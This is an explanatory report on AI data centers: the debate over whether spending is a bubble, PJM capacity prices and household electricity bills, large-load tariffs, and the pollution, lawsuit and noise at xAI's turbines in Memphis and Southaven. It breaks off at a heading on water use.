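People who call the AI boom a bubble usually start from the gap between spending and sales. At $39 billion per gigawatt, $650 billion of capital expenditure would build almost 17 GW in a year. At $17 billion of revenue per gigawatt, those sites would need about $280 billion a year from customers, and the next year's construction would need about another $280 billion a year. OpenAI expected about $36 billion of revenue in 2026, and Anthropic had $33 billion in the first nine months. This comparison overstates the gap because Google and Meta also use their computers to sell advertising, and some of the spending is for ordinary cloud services. But the gap would still be large if only half of the spending were for AI.

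Debt makes it more dangerous if the returns on AI fall short of expectations. In December 2025 the Bank of England reported industry estimates that AI infrastructure would cost more than $5 trillion over five years, and that about half of the money would come from outside the largest technology firms' own cash flow, mostly as debt. After the telecommunications crash of 2001, buyers picked up fiber-optic cable cheaply and used it for decades. A crash in AI would also leave useful buildings and grid connections, but most of the chips would be worth little after five years.

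The companies' best defense of these plans is their growth. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was twelve times that of a year earlier. Few businesses of any size have ever grown that fast. The company also says that customers want more computing than it can supply. Its $5 billion of expensive short-term rentals supports this claim, because a company with idle machines would not rent more. In the telecommunications boom, by contrast, much of the new cable carried no traffic.

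That evidence is strong for the capacity running today but much weaker for payments due in the 2030s. Euronews' *Anthropic swings to loss as massive compute bill looms over IPO* (2026) reports that revenue rose 47 percent from the second quarter to the third, after rising 144 percent the quarter before. Anthropic expects its growth rate to decline. At 47 percent a quarter, revenue would take about nine months to reach the $213 billion a year that the commitments require. At 47 percent a year, it would take three years, which is barely soon enough. Falling prices are another danger, since open-weight models reach similar abilities within months. Anthropic said that cheaper new models and discounts had reduced its growth that quarter by about $600 million.

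The word "bubble" also covers two claims. One is that AI is not useful enough to justify the data centers, but that is hard to maintain when sales are growing at this rate. The other is that investors have paid or borrowed too much for a technology that works. This could be true even if AI becomes as capable as the companies predict, because competition might pass most of the benefit to customers. Residents and county officials also have reason to worry about this second possibility, since a data center's landlord can go bankrupt even if the technology succeeds.

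### The effect on the economy

The construction boom has added less to the US economy than its size suggests. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centers had so far raised US gross domestic product (GDP) by about 0.3 percent, or a little over $90 billion in an economy of roughly $31 trillion. The effect is small because GDP counts what a country produces, and most of the money goes to chips and other equipment made abroad. Furman's estimate doubles to about 0.6 percent when he includes the extra spending by people whose shares have risen in value. He calls the evidence that AI has made workers more productive "debatable and not large".

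Claims that data centers account for most of the country's growth, or that the economy will collapse without them, are therefore exaggerated. The larger danger comes from financial markets. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, along with tighter credit, would reduce world growth by 0.4 percentage points from its forecast of 3.3 percent, which would be a slowdown rather than a global recession. But the estimate assumes a moderate fall, and the industry has since signed hundreds of billions of dollars of new commitments.

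## Effects on electricity bills

A household's electricity bill pays for power plants and their fuel, high-voltage transmission lines, and local wires. A large data center can raise the cost of all three for everyone on the same grid. It can also lower bills by sharing the cost of existing plants and wires. Which effect is larger depends on how much new equipment the data center needs, who pays for it, and whether the region has power to spare.

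### How a data center can raise or lower a bill

In regions with a capacity market, higher expected demand raises the price that every plant receives for being available, and all customers pay it. Higher demand also raises the price of the energy itself, because grid operators run the cheapest plants first and the most expensive plant they need at a given hour sets the price for all of them. If a data center needs new lines or plants, the utility usually recovers the cost, plus a profit, over decades, and state regulators decide how to divide it among customers. If the project then shrinks or fails, the other customers may have to pay for equipment that nobody uses.

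A data center can lower bills by spreading a utility's fixed costs over more electricity sales. Suppose a utility has $2 billion a year of fixed costs and sells 20 TWh, so it collects 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. A new 1 GW data center then adds 6.1 TWh a year of sales. The table shows the effect on a household that uses 10,600 kilowatt-hours a year, about the American average, if all customers pay the same fixed cost per kilowatt-hour.

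| Situation | Fixed costs per year | Sales | Cost per kilowatt-hour | Household's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $2.0 billion | 20 TWh | 10.0 cents | $1,060 |
| It needs $300 million a year of new equipment | $2.3 billion | 26.1 TWh | 8.8 cents | $934 |
| It needs $900 million a year of new equipment | $2.9 billion | 26.1 TWh | 11.1 cents | $1,178 |
| The utility builds the $300 million version, but the data center never opens | $2.3 billion | 20 TWh | 11.5 cents | $1,219 |

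The data center pays $610 million a year toward fixed costs (6.1 TWh at 10 cents per kWh), so the household gains only if serving the data center adds less than that to those costs. Large customers often negotiate lower rates. If this one paid $400 million, the added costs would have to be below $400 million for the household to gain. A county official can check this by asking the utility how much the data center will pay each year and how much it will cost to serve.

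### A household's capacity cost in PJM

PJM's grid serves 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. Each of its capacity auctions covers a year starting in June. PJM first forecasts peak demand, including from data centers that utilities expect to open, and adds a reserve. Plant owners then offer their capacity, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers. Every accepted plant gets the same price, so a few extra gigawatts of expected demand can raise the payment to all of them.

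The latest auction, in July 2026, covered June 2028 to May 2029. The price reached the legal cap of $325 per megawatt-day, and PJM still bought 6,831 MW less than its reliability standard requires (PJM, 2026). PJM will therefore have thinner reserves, though blackouts are not certain.

A household's yearly cost is the auction price multiplied by the household's share of capacity and by 365. The example assumes a share of 3 kilowatts (0.003 MW), about 2.5 times an average home's typical draw, because many homes run air conditioners when demand peaks. The prices come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

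| Year, June to May | Price per megawatt-day | Household's yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2018/19 | $164.77 | $180 |
| 2021/22 | $140.00 | $153 |
| 2023/24 | $34.13 | $37 |
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $32 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $296 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $360 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $365 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $356 |

Between 2024/25 and 2028/29, the household's cost rises by $324 a year, or $27 a month. The first increase, in June 2025, was $22 a month. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports a consistent figure from the utility AEP Ohio, which told its residential customers to expect a $27 increase that month and attributed it partly to data centers.

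The size of the price increase depends heavily on the starting year. The latest price is eleven times the 2024/25 price, which was the lowest in the eleven years PJM lists, but only about twice the 2018/19 price, before adjusting for inflation. The elevenfold figure also overstates the rise for some customers, because parts of the region paid more than $28.92 in 2024/25. In addition, PJM began rating plants more strictly in 2025/26, so a megawatt of capacity now represents more dependable power and customers need to buy fewer megawatts.

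Many households will not pay the amounts in the table, since some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts that protect their customers from the auction price. PJM therefore warns that the latest auction's $16.4 billion total is not the total cost to customers. Residents can ask their utility how it buys capacity and what share it assigns to their home, often called the peak load contribution.

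The cap has kept prices well below what they would have been. PJM reran the latest auction without it and got prices of $554.72 in most of the region and $776.69 around Chicago. The lower price would cost the example household $607 a year. The simulation used plant owners' actual offers, which might have been different without a cap. Federal regulators have extended the cap through the 2029/30 auction, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026), so it does not yet protect customers after May 2030.

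High prices are meant to attract new plants, but so far most of the money has gone to existing ones. Only 525 MW of the 138,318 MW bought in PJM's latest auction came from new or upgraded generation. PJM held the auction about 23 months before the capacity was due, which left too little time to order and build a large gas plant. PJM also acknowledges that a price cap can reduce investment.

### How much of the increase comes from data centers

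The most cited estimates come from Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's markets. It recalculates each auction without data centers in the demand forecast and compares the result with the actual one. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $29.4 billion in capacity charges over four auctions to data centers, or 46 percent of the total. The breakdown below combines that report with the firm's earlier results.

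| Year | Data centers in the forecast | Total charges | Attributed to data centers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 7.9 GW | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% |
| 2026/27 | 12.0 GW | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027/28 | 17.1 GW | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028/29 | 21.5 GW | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |

News reports can give different figures for the same result. Monitoring Analytics' *Complaint of the Independent Market Monitor for PJM* (2025) states that data centers increased the 2026/27 charges by 82 percent. This is the same $7.3 billion, expressed as a percentage of what the charges would have been without data centers rather than of the actual total. For the first three auctions, Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid’s Power Cost* (2026) gives $23.1 billion, while Utility Dive gives $21.3 billion because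 it counts only forecast data center growth and excludes existing data centers.

Data centers' forecast demand nearly tripled over the four auctions, but the cap stopped the price from rising with it, so the falling share does not mean that data centers are having less effect. Monitoring Analytics calculated that they would have added $14.2 billion in 2026/27, the first year with a cap, if there had been no cap.

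Data centers pay part of the $16.4 billion total for 2028/29 themselves, so other customers bear less than the full $6.3 billion that data centers add. Data centers account for about 13 percent of forecast peak demand. If they pay 13 percent of the total, other customers pay $14.3 billion, about $4.2 billion more than the $10.1 billion they would pay if there were no data centers. By the same rough calculation, the household in the example would pay about $252 without data centers instead of $356, so data centers add around $100 a year to its bill.

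According to Monitoring Analytics, data centers added $11.11 to the wholesale cost of each megawatt-hour through capacity prices in the first half of 2026. For a household that uses 10.6 megawatt-hours a year, that comes to $118, which is similar to the first estimate.

These calculations remove data centers from the forecast and keep everything else the same. The same method can attribute large costs to other causes too. In 2024 Monitoring Analytics estimated that the new way of rating plants had added $4.4 billion to the cost of the 2025/26 auction, Utility Dive reported. Adding that to the $9.3 billion for data centers would leave only $1 billion of the $14.7 billion total for everything else, less than half the cost of the previous auction. The two estimates must therefore count some of the same money. This can happen when supply is only slightly short, because removing either cause can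 end the shortage.

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, put most of the blame on PJM. They rebuilt the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs and estimate that its errors cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm sells access to the rebuilt model, so it benefits from the attention. Their explanation is compatible with the monitor's, because a badly designed auction does more harm when new demand makes power scarce. PJM attributed the shortfall in its 2027/28 auction to a surge in data center demand and to supply chain problems.

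According to RTO Insider, the monitor accepts that supply might eventually have become tight without data centers, but slowly enough for the market to respond. Its estimate is therefore best read as the cost of demand growing faster than new plants could come online.

PJM's total wholesale cost rose from $76.16 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2025 to $114.50 in the first half of 2026. Energy prices accounted for 61 percent of the increase and capacity for 34 percent. In Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026), Joseph Bowring, the president of PJM's market monitor, says that data centers have raised energy and transmission costs too. The $11.11 figure leaves those effects out, so it understates the total effect of data centers. But data centers did not cause the whole increase. Electricity use grew by only 2.5 percent, and energy averaged $155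 per megawatt-hour in January compared with $40 to $48 from March through June, which suggests that winter conditions contributed substantially.

### Why other studies find lower prices

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle reached a more favorable result in 2025. They compared average retail electricity prices across US states from 2019 to 2024 and found that load growth tended to accompany lower prices. An extra 10 percent of growth was associated with prices about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower, which would save the example household about $64 a year. This is expected when a grid has spare capacity, because its fixed costs are spread over more kilowatt-hours.

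The result covers all growth in demand, not just growth from data centers, and cheap electricity may have attracted some of that growth. A state's average price can also fall without any household paying less. If homes pay 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and data centers pay 8, the average falls as data centers use a larger share of the power. The residential rate is therefore a better guide to household bills.

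A December 2024 report by JLARC, Virginia's legislative audit commission, found that data centers in the state, which has more of them than any other, were paying their full share of costs under existing rates. It also projected that new power plants and transmission lines would add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical Dominion Energy household's bill by 2040. Companies often cite the first finding and critics the second, but the two are consistent because regulators can divide costs fairly even as rising total costs increase everyone's bills.

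*Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025), by Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School, is more skeptical about fairness. It reviews nearly 50 regulatory proceedings and describes how utilities can shift data centers' costs to other customers. Utilities negotiate special contracts with data centers and keep many of the terms confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the price covers the cost. Utilities also earn profits on what they build, which gives them a reason to attract large customers with discounts. Because federal and state regulators each control only part of the bill, households can end up paying for lines built mainly for data centers. The paper is good evidence that costs can be shifted in these ways, but it doesn't estimate how much money has been shifted.

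Econometric work from 2026 examines places that gain data centers. According to Ma's summary, studies by Alvarez and colleagues, Yue and Zeng, and Ao and colleagues found that wages and house prices rose, but so did electricity prices. Studies that compare counties can miss much of the effect of a capacity market. If every county in PJM pays a higher auction price, comparing two of them will not show the increase.

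These findings conflict less than they seem to because they cover different times and places. The Berkeley Lab and Brattle data end in 2024, before the June 2025 jump in PJM's capacity price. They also include states with spare power, where a new customer mainly helps pay for existing equipment. PJM is now short of capacity, so new demand there raises the price of all capacity. Prices probably also depend on how quickly new plants are built to meet demand. Ma found that data centers were associated with more new generating capacity in the West and less in the Northeast, but did not test whether this explains differences in price.

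An estimate from PJM is a poor guide to bills in Texas, which has no capacity market, or in a state where one utility owns most of the plants. A favorable national average from 2019 to 2024 is also a poor guide to bills in Ohio in 2028.

### Where the 267 percent figure comes from

In September 2025, Bloomberg compared wholesale electricity prices at thousands of points on the grid with prices five years earlier. It reported that in some areas near data centers, wholesale electricity cost "as much as" 267 percent more for a single month. Campaigners and politicians often say that electricity prices near data centers have risen 267 percent, but the figure is the largest increase Bloomberg found, not the average, and it does not describe household bills.

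The increase also looked larger because it was measured from 2020, when the pandemic had reduced demand and natural gas was unusually cheap. Most of the places with rising prices were within 50 miles of significant data center activity, but so are many large cities, where prices could have risen for other reasons.

A household's electricity bill can rise by a much smaller percentage than the wholesale price because the bill also covers wires and other costs. In a hypothetical case, the wholesale price rises 267 percent, from 1.5 to 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the household's other costs stay at 10 cents. Its total then rises from 11.5 to 15.5 cents, a smaller but still painful increase of 35 percent. For comparison, overall US residential prices rose by roughly 30 percent between 2020 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation.

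### Paying for projects that shrink or fail

PJM's customers are already committed to paying for demand that may not appear. Utility Dive reports that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion attributed to data centers in the 2027/28 auction was for facilities that had not yet been built. If some of them never open, the region will have more spare capacity than it expected. That capacity has some value as a reserve, but customers will have paid a shortage price for it.

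When a utility builds power plants mainly for one customer, its other customers can be exposed to the cost long after that customer's contract ends. In August 2025, Louisiana regulators approved three gas plants, at a cost of about $3.2 billion, mainly to serve Meta's Hyperion campus. Meta's contract with the utility, Entergy, runs for 15 years, while gas plants usually last at least 30. If Meta leaves when the contract ends and no other large customer replaces it, Entergy's remaining customers could have to pay the rest of the plants' cost. Whether that would be a loss depends on how much they need the power by then.

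A customer's contract adequately protects investors and residents if it lasts as long as the utility plans to take to recover its costs. A 15-year contract is long enough for equipment paid off in 15 years, but it covers only half of the recovery period for a plant paid off over 30 years.

### How large-load tariffs work

A large-load tariff puts some of these risks in writing. It usually applies above a size threshold and has several parts that work together.

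| Clause | What the customer must do | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Contract length | Stay for a set number of years, often after a period of gradual growth | Leaving before the equipment is paid for |
| Minimum payment | Pay for a set share of the contracted power even if it uses less | A project that opens smaller than planned |
| Collateral | Provide cash or a bank guarantee, unless its finances are strong | A tenant that cannot pay what it owes |
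| Exit fee | Pay a set sum to leave early | Cancellation |

Consider a hypothetical 500 MW data center that pays $10 per kilowatt each month for the use of the wires. With an 85 percent minimum, it owes at least

500,000 kW × 0.85 × $10 = $4.25 million a month.

If the data center's demand peaks at only 300 MW, it would pay $3 million a month without the minimum-payment clause. The clause raises that to $4.25 million, which spares other customers $1.25 million a month. An exit fee equal to three years of minimum payments would be $153 million. If the utility still has $200 million to recover on equipment built for the site, the remaining $47 million goes unpaid unless another customer takes over the connection. Without collateral, the utility may be unable to collect even the $153 million, since the tenant could be a company whose only asset is the lease.

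Ohio regulators approved AEP Ohio's tariff in July 2025. It requires new data centers above 25 MW to pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, including the period while their demand gradually grows. They must also show that they can afford this, and they must pay a fee if they cancel. AEP Ohio's queue of data center requests then shrank by more than half, apparently because the tariff discouraged duplicate and speculative ones.

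The tariff could not have prevented the $27 increase of June 2025, even if it had started earlier. AEP Ohio delivers power but does not own the plants that generate it, so the minimum payment protects customers from the cost of unused wires but not from high auction prices. A shorter queue could help indirectly by making PJM's forecast more realistic. The regional total does not show this effect, since data center demand in PJM's forecast rose from 17.1 GW to 21.5 GW between the last two auctions.

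Dominion's tariff also covers generation, because the company owns power plants. In November 2025, Virginia regulators created a new rate class for customers of 25 MW or more. Those customers must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted transmission and distribution demand and 60 percent of their generation demand. If a data center uses none of its contracted power, up to 40 percent of the generation charge could go unpaid, though Dominion may be able to sell the unused power. The rate class starts on January 1, 2027, so it has no results yet.

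To address the auction price directly, Monitoring Analytics proposes that data centers contract for their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts, so that other customers would not pay for capacity that data centers never use. Bowring told Utility Dive that this is the only way for technology companies to keep their pledge to protect consumers from higher prices. The proposal could face the same accusation of discrimination that contributed to the failure of PJM's own plan in October.

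The next regular auction, for 2029/30, is due in December 2026. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* that the monitor and state ratepayer advocates have asked PJM to postpone it until data centers are excluded from the forecast, warning that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily. The price cap still applies, so a household can already estimate the most it might pay. At a price near $325 per megawatt-day, a 3-kilowatt share would again cost about $356 for the year.

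## Air pollution, noise and water near the sites

People who live near a data center may hear it, breathe the exhaust from its power plant and share its water supply. Many of the figures quoted for these effects assume the equipment runs at full output, others come from a computer model, and only a few are measurements.

### The turbines in Memphis and Southaven

The best-documented case involves xAI, now SpaceX's AI division. In spring 2024 it began building Colossus 1 in South Memphis, Tennessee, next to historically Black neighborhoods. A year later the Southern Environmental Law Center released thermal images showing that the company had been running more than 30 gas turbines there without permits, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. In June 2025, Sainz (2025) reported that the civil rights organization NAACP and an environmental group intended to sue. Colossus 1's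 2025 permit covers 15 turbines and requires selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which uses ammonia and a catalyst to remove most of the nitrogen oxides from exhaust.

For Colossus 2, xAI put its turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told the company that the turbines needed no air permit. The regulator considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay less than 12 months. The first turbines arrived in August.

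Estimates of the fleet's size more than doubled during 2026:

| Date | Turbines | Capacity | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | At least 27 | At least 495 MW | The NAACP's complaint |
| July 14, 2026 | 59 | Not given | Reuters, from emails between xAI's consultants and the regulator |
| July 2026 | 69 | About 1,775 MW | Mississippi regulators |

The company had acknowledged 27 turbines. Pakistan Today's *xAI turbines near Black communities face permit scrutiny* (2026) recounts the Reuters analysis, and Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, in Scientific American, gives the regulators' count. The numbers differ partly because the fleet grew quickly that spring.

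### The lawsuit and the company's defense

On April 14, 2026, the NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech under the Clean Air Act, which lets private groups enforce its rules. The complaint, published by Earthjustice (2026), a legal group that represents the NAACP, asks the court to require pollution controls, impose civil penalties and stop the turbines until the companies get permits. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum penalty as $124,426 a day for each violation.

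A year of one violation would therefore cost at most

$124,426 × 365 = $45 million.

Gaffney cites an estimate that AI data centers can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, so about 4 MW would earn $45 million in a year. If the court treated each of the 69 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $3.1 billion a year. A shutdown order would probably worry the company more than a penalty at the lower end of that range.

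xAI's defense was that it had relied on the regulator's letter. It also argued that the Constitution does not allow private groups to bring such suits. The Justice Department supported the company in June and asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a shutdown would threaten national security. A Pentagon official declared that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. The Pentagon was also a customer, with a contract worth up to $200 million.

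The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) joined the request in July, Kanu and Wittenberg (2026) reported in *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*. But in January the agency had said that temporary turbines above the emission thresholds must still get permits.

On October 19, Judge Debra Brown ruled that the federal government could take part in the case but not end it, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). On October 30, she rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. She accepted that the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its position but held that this position did not bind the court. She also held that the turbines are not mobile sources under the federal rules Mississippi has adopted, and that private suits are constitutional.

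The second ruling badly weakens xAI's main defense, but the court has not decided whether the company broke the law. If xAI did, the regulator's letter could still reduce the penalty, because the Clean Air Act requires courts to consider a violator's good faith.

In July xAI agreed with the state regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). A September amendment sets deadlines between March and July 2027 for most of the turbines without SCR. By then the fleet will have been there for nearly two years. A permanent gas plant of about 1,240 MW is under construction at the same site, and its permit requires SCR and continuous emission monitoring. In early November Harress (2026), in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*, reported that Musk had announced two more data centers in Southaven.

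Two requests could change the timetable. The plaintiffs asked the court to stop the turbines while the case proceeds, and the court set a hearing on that request for August 24, according to Greenberg Traurig, a law firm. xAI asked a federal appeals court to pause the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The docket, 3:26-cv-00074 in the Northern District of Mississippi, tracks both requests.

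### What the satellites measured

The turbines' hourly emissions are not publicly reported, and the nearest recently active government monitor for nitrogen dioxide is about 25 kilometers away. Qiang, Huang and colleagues instead used two satellite instruments in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026), including TEMPO, which scans North America every daylight hour. They compared the air within 5 kilometers of the turbines with the air in similar areas 10 to 20 kilometers away, then compared 2026 with the same days and hours in 2024 and 2025. This removes most of the effect of regional pollution and the seasons.

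From April to July 2026, nitrogen dioxide near the turbines rose about 49 percent from its earlier level, relative to the comparison area (95 percent confidence interval, roughly 26 to 74 percent). In August and September, the absolute increase was 2.4 times as large. Data from the second instrument, TROPOMI, also showed an increase, and the increase at Southaven was the most unusual among 656 US urban locations in any year since 2020.

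Several checks point to the turbines as the cause of the increase in nitrogen dioxide. The gas rose as the fleet grew, extended downwind and built up when winds were weak. Two nearby power plants would have had to emit about 75 times their combined emissions to cause the same increase. Construction dust and trucks are also poor explanations, because the researchers found no increase at Southaven before the turbines arrived, or at a large data center campus under construction in Louisiana.

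The increase fell by half within about 3.9 kilometers of the turbines. Qiang and colleagues define the hotspot as the area where the increase exceeded a set threshold, and estimate that 116,000 people live there (103,000 to 138,000). Of these residents, 76 percent are Black and about two-thirds live in Tennessee, whose regulators did not authorize the turbines.

A satellite instrument measures the total nitrogen dioxide in the column of lower atmosphere above a place, not the concentration at the height where people breathe. The measurements can therefore show that pollution increased and where, but only a monitor on the ground could show whether the air in a given street exceeded the legal limit. As a further test of their explanation, the researchers expect the increase to shrink clearly once the turbines without SCR are removed.

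### Why the emission estimates disagree

Published estimates of the turbines' nitrogen oxide emissions differ widely, mostly because they cover different numbers of turbines and are based on different assumptions about how hard the turbines run.

| Source | Nitrogen oxides per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NAACP's complaint | About 1,700 tons | What 27 turbines could emit |
| Reuters | Nearly 2,500 short tons | 30 turbines running all year at 80 percent of capacity |
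| Qiang and colleagues | About 2,090 short tons (1,900 metric tons) | The fleet's estimated operation from April to July 2026, extended to a year |

The Tom's Hardware article *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives a higher figure in its headline, over 5,000 tons, and describes it as an allegation.

Reuters calculated potential emissions, so its total for 30 turbines is larger than Qiang and colleagues' total for the whole fleet. Qiang and colleagues' emission rates imply that the fleet produced about 590 MW on average, while its installed capacity grew from 1.0 GW in April to about 1.8 GW in July. Many turbines were therefore idle, running at part load, or present for only part of the period.

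Potential emissions are the right figure for deciding whether a plant needs a permit, and every estimate is at least 17 times the 100-short-ton threshold that Reuters cites. A health estimate should use actual emissions.

### From emissions to deaths to dollars

Health estimates for power plants usually focus on fine particles, which contribute to heart and lung disease. Nitrogen oxides turn partly into such particles as they drift downwind. Researchers first estimate the emissions, then use an air-quality model to work out how much they raise particle levels in each place. The third step applies a risk estimate from long-term studies of mortality:

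extra deaths = adults exposed × yearly death rate × added risk per microgram × added micrograms.

Suppose emissions add 0.01 micrograms of particles per cubic meter to the air of 10 million adults, of whom 1 percent die each year. If each microgram raises the risk of death by 0.6 percent, then

10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.006 × 0.01 = 6 extra deaths a year.

The last step puts a value on those deaths, based on what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $110 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $11 million to prevent one expected death.

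For Southaven, Qiang and colleagues estimate emissions of 216 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, or

216 × 8,760 = 1.89 million kilograms a year.

In the main model, this pollution causes about 4.4 premature deaths a year, valued at $49 million in 2019 dollars, or $11 million per death and $26,000 per metric ton.

The estimated number of deaths depends heavily on the model. A second air-quality model gives 6.0 deaths, and using a newer study of mortality risk raises the main estimate to 8.5. All three estimates leave out particles that the turbines emit directly, the effect of nitrogen oxides on ozone, and childhood asthma linked to nitrogen dioxide.

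The headline of a Reuters article carried by The Star, *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026), matches where nitrogen dioxide is concentrated. The estimated deaths are more spread out, because the particles form over hours as the wind carries the exhaust away. Only half occur within about 150 kilometers, and 82 percent are outside Mississippi.

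### What pollution controls would achieve

Turbines without selective catalytic reduction (SCR) generated about 78 percent of the fleet's electricity but emitted 98 percent of its nitrogen oxides. Adding SCR to them would prevent about 88 percent of the estimated deaths. Fourteen mobile units in the fleet already have SCR, so the technology works on trailer-mounted turbines.

Whether the controls are worth their cost depends on how long they stay in use. On a new turbine that runs for 30 years, SCR prevents damage worth about 1.5 times its cost. Over one year it prevents damage worth 18 percent of its cost, so a regulator who considers a single short stay will reject it, even though the turbine may move to another site and run for decades. If Mississippi counts only deaths within the state, SCR is not worth its cost even over 30 years.

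Per megawatt-hour, the turbines' nitrogen oxides do about 3.6 times as much harm as those from the grid power that the data center would otherwise use. But some grid power comes from coal, which emits more sulfur dioxide and particles than gas. When Qiang and colleagues include those pollutants, the turbines and the grid do about equal damage in their main model. With SCR on every turbine, the turbines would do less harm than the grid.

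Under the schedule for removing the turbines, authorizations for all the units with selective catalytic reduction (SCR) expire at the end of 2026. The units still authorized to run in January will therefore have an emission rate about 16 percent higher than that of the units authorized to run in December. A regulator could avoid this increase by requiring the cleanest turbines to run first and be removed last.

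### Two national estimates

"The Unpaid Toll", a December 2024 paper by Yuelin Han, Shaolei Ren and colleagues, applied the same method to all US data centers. It projected that their health costs from power plants, backup generators and chip manufacturing could reach about $20 billion a year by 2030. A 2026 version is titled "Health-Informed Computing". Nicholas Muller's 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research covers both air pollution and greenhouse gases, so its total includes climate damage that the $20 billion leaves out.

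That difference alone can be worth billions of dollars. US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, and the average American power plant emits roughly 0.37 metric tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, which gives about 71 million metric tons. The climate cost is $3.6 billion at $51 of damage per ton, the figure the US government used in 2021, and $13.5 billion at $190, the figure EPA adopted in 2023. A fair comparison of the two papers would exclude climate damage and cover only air pollution.

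Pollution estimates also depend on the year, because data centers' electricity use could more than triple between 2024 and 2030, and on the source of the extra power. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid list about 13 times as much nitrogen oxide per unit of electricity from a coal plant without emission controls as from gas. They recommend using the emissions of the plants that increase their output to meet new demand, which can differ considerably from the grid's average.

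### Measured noise and simulated noise

Measurements near operating data centers are scarce. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid give a range of 40 to 59 A-weighted decibels (dBA) for noise in nearby communities. This unit gives less weight to low-pitched sounds because human ears are less sensitive to them.

Data centers make noise all night, which counts more heavily under EPA's guideline for outdoor noise. The guideline is a day-night average of 55 dBA, calculated by adding 10 decibels to every reading between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. A constant hum of 50 dBA has a day-night average of 56, which exceeds the guideline. The reported range therefore includes some sites that meet the guideline and others that don't.

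*FDTD Model of Noise Pollution from an AI Data Center* (Buxton, 2026) simulates noise from a site under construction in Beaver County, Pennsylvania. Buxton assumed that the equipment would produce 100 decibels at a distance of 10 meters, all at a low pitch of 100 hertz, and calculated how the sound would travel over the surrounding hills. In the simulation, steep slopes facing the site were louder than distance alone would predict, and places behind a ridge were much quieter. These results are useful for deciding where to put a sound barrier or a microphone, but they don't show how loud the site will be, because they depend on the assumed 100 decibels. If the equipment produces 90 decibels instead, every result falls by 10 decibels.

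Unweighted results can also make noise seem worse than it is. Over open ground, 100 decibels at 10 meters fades to about 60 at one kilometer. A-weighting subtracts about 19 decibels at 100 hertz, leaving 41 dBA, just above the World Health Organization's nighttime guideline of 40 dBA outdoors. Comparing the unweighted 60 with that A-weighted guideline would seriously overstate the excess. But A-weighting can understate the problem for people sensitive to low-frequency sound, which walls block poorly.

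The public evidence on noise at Southaven is mainly testimony. Residents told CBS News about migraines, ringing ears and sleepless nights (*Mississippi homeowners blame a noisy data center plant for sleepless nights*). Gaffney heard a constant drone that a $7 million sound wall did little to muffle. Residents have also filed a proposed class action, and xAI and SpaceX have asked the court to throw out several of its claims (Law360, *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*). The complaints are good evidence that the noise disturbs people, but determining whether it exceeds a given limit would require readings at their homes.

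A useful noise study would include the following:

| Part of the study | Reason |
|---|---|
| Readings at the nearest homes before the site opens | Separates the site's noise from traffic |
| Several weeks of readings, including nights and hot days | Fans run faster in heat, and still night air can carry sound farther |
| A-weighted levels plus separate low-frequency levels | A-weighting hides much of a hum |
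| The equipment running during each reading | A half-empty building is quieter than a full one |
| A forecast for the finished site, with generator tests shown separately | Averages hide short, loud events |

The fourth item would have mattered at Southaven. Going from 27 to 69 similar turbines at the same distance raises the noise by

10 × log₁₀(69 ÷ 27) = 4 decibels.

A study done with 27 turbines would have been out of date within months.

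### Why a small share of the water can strain a town

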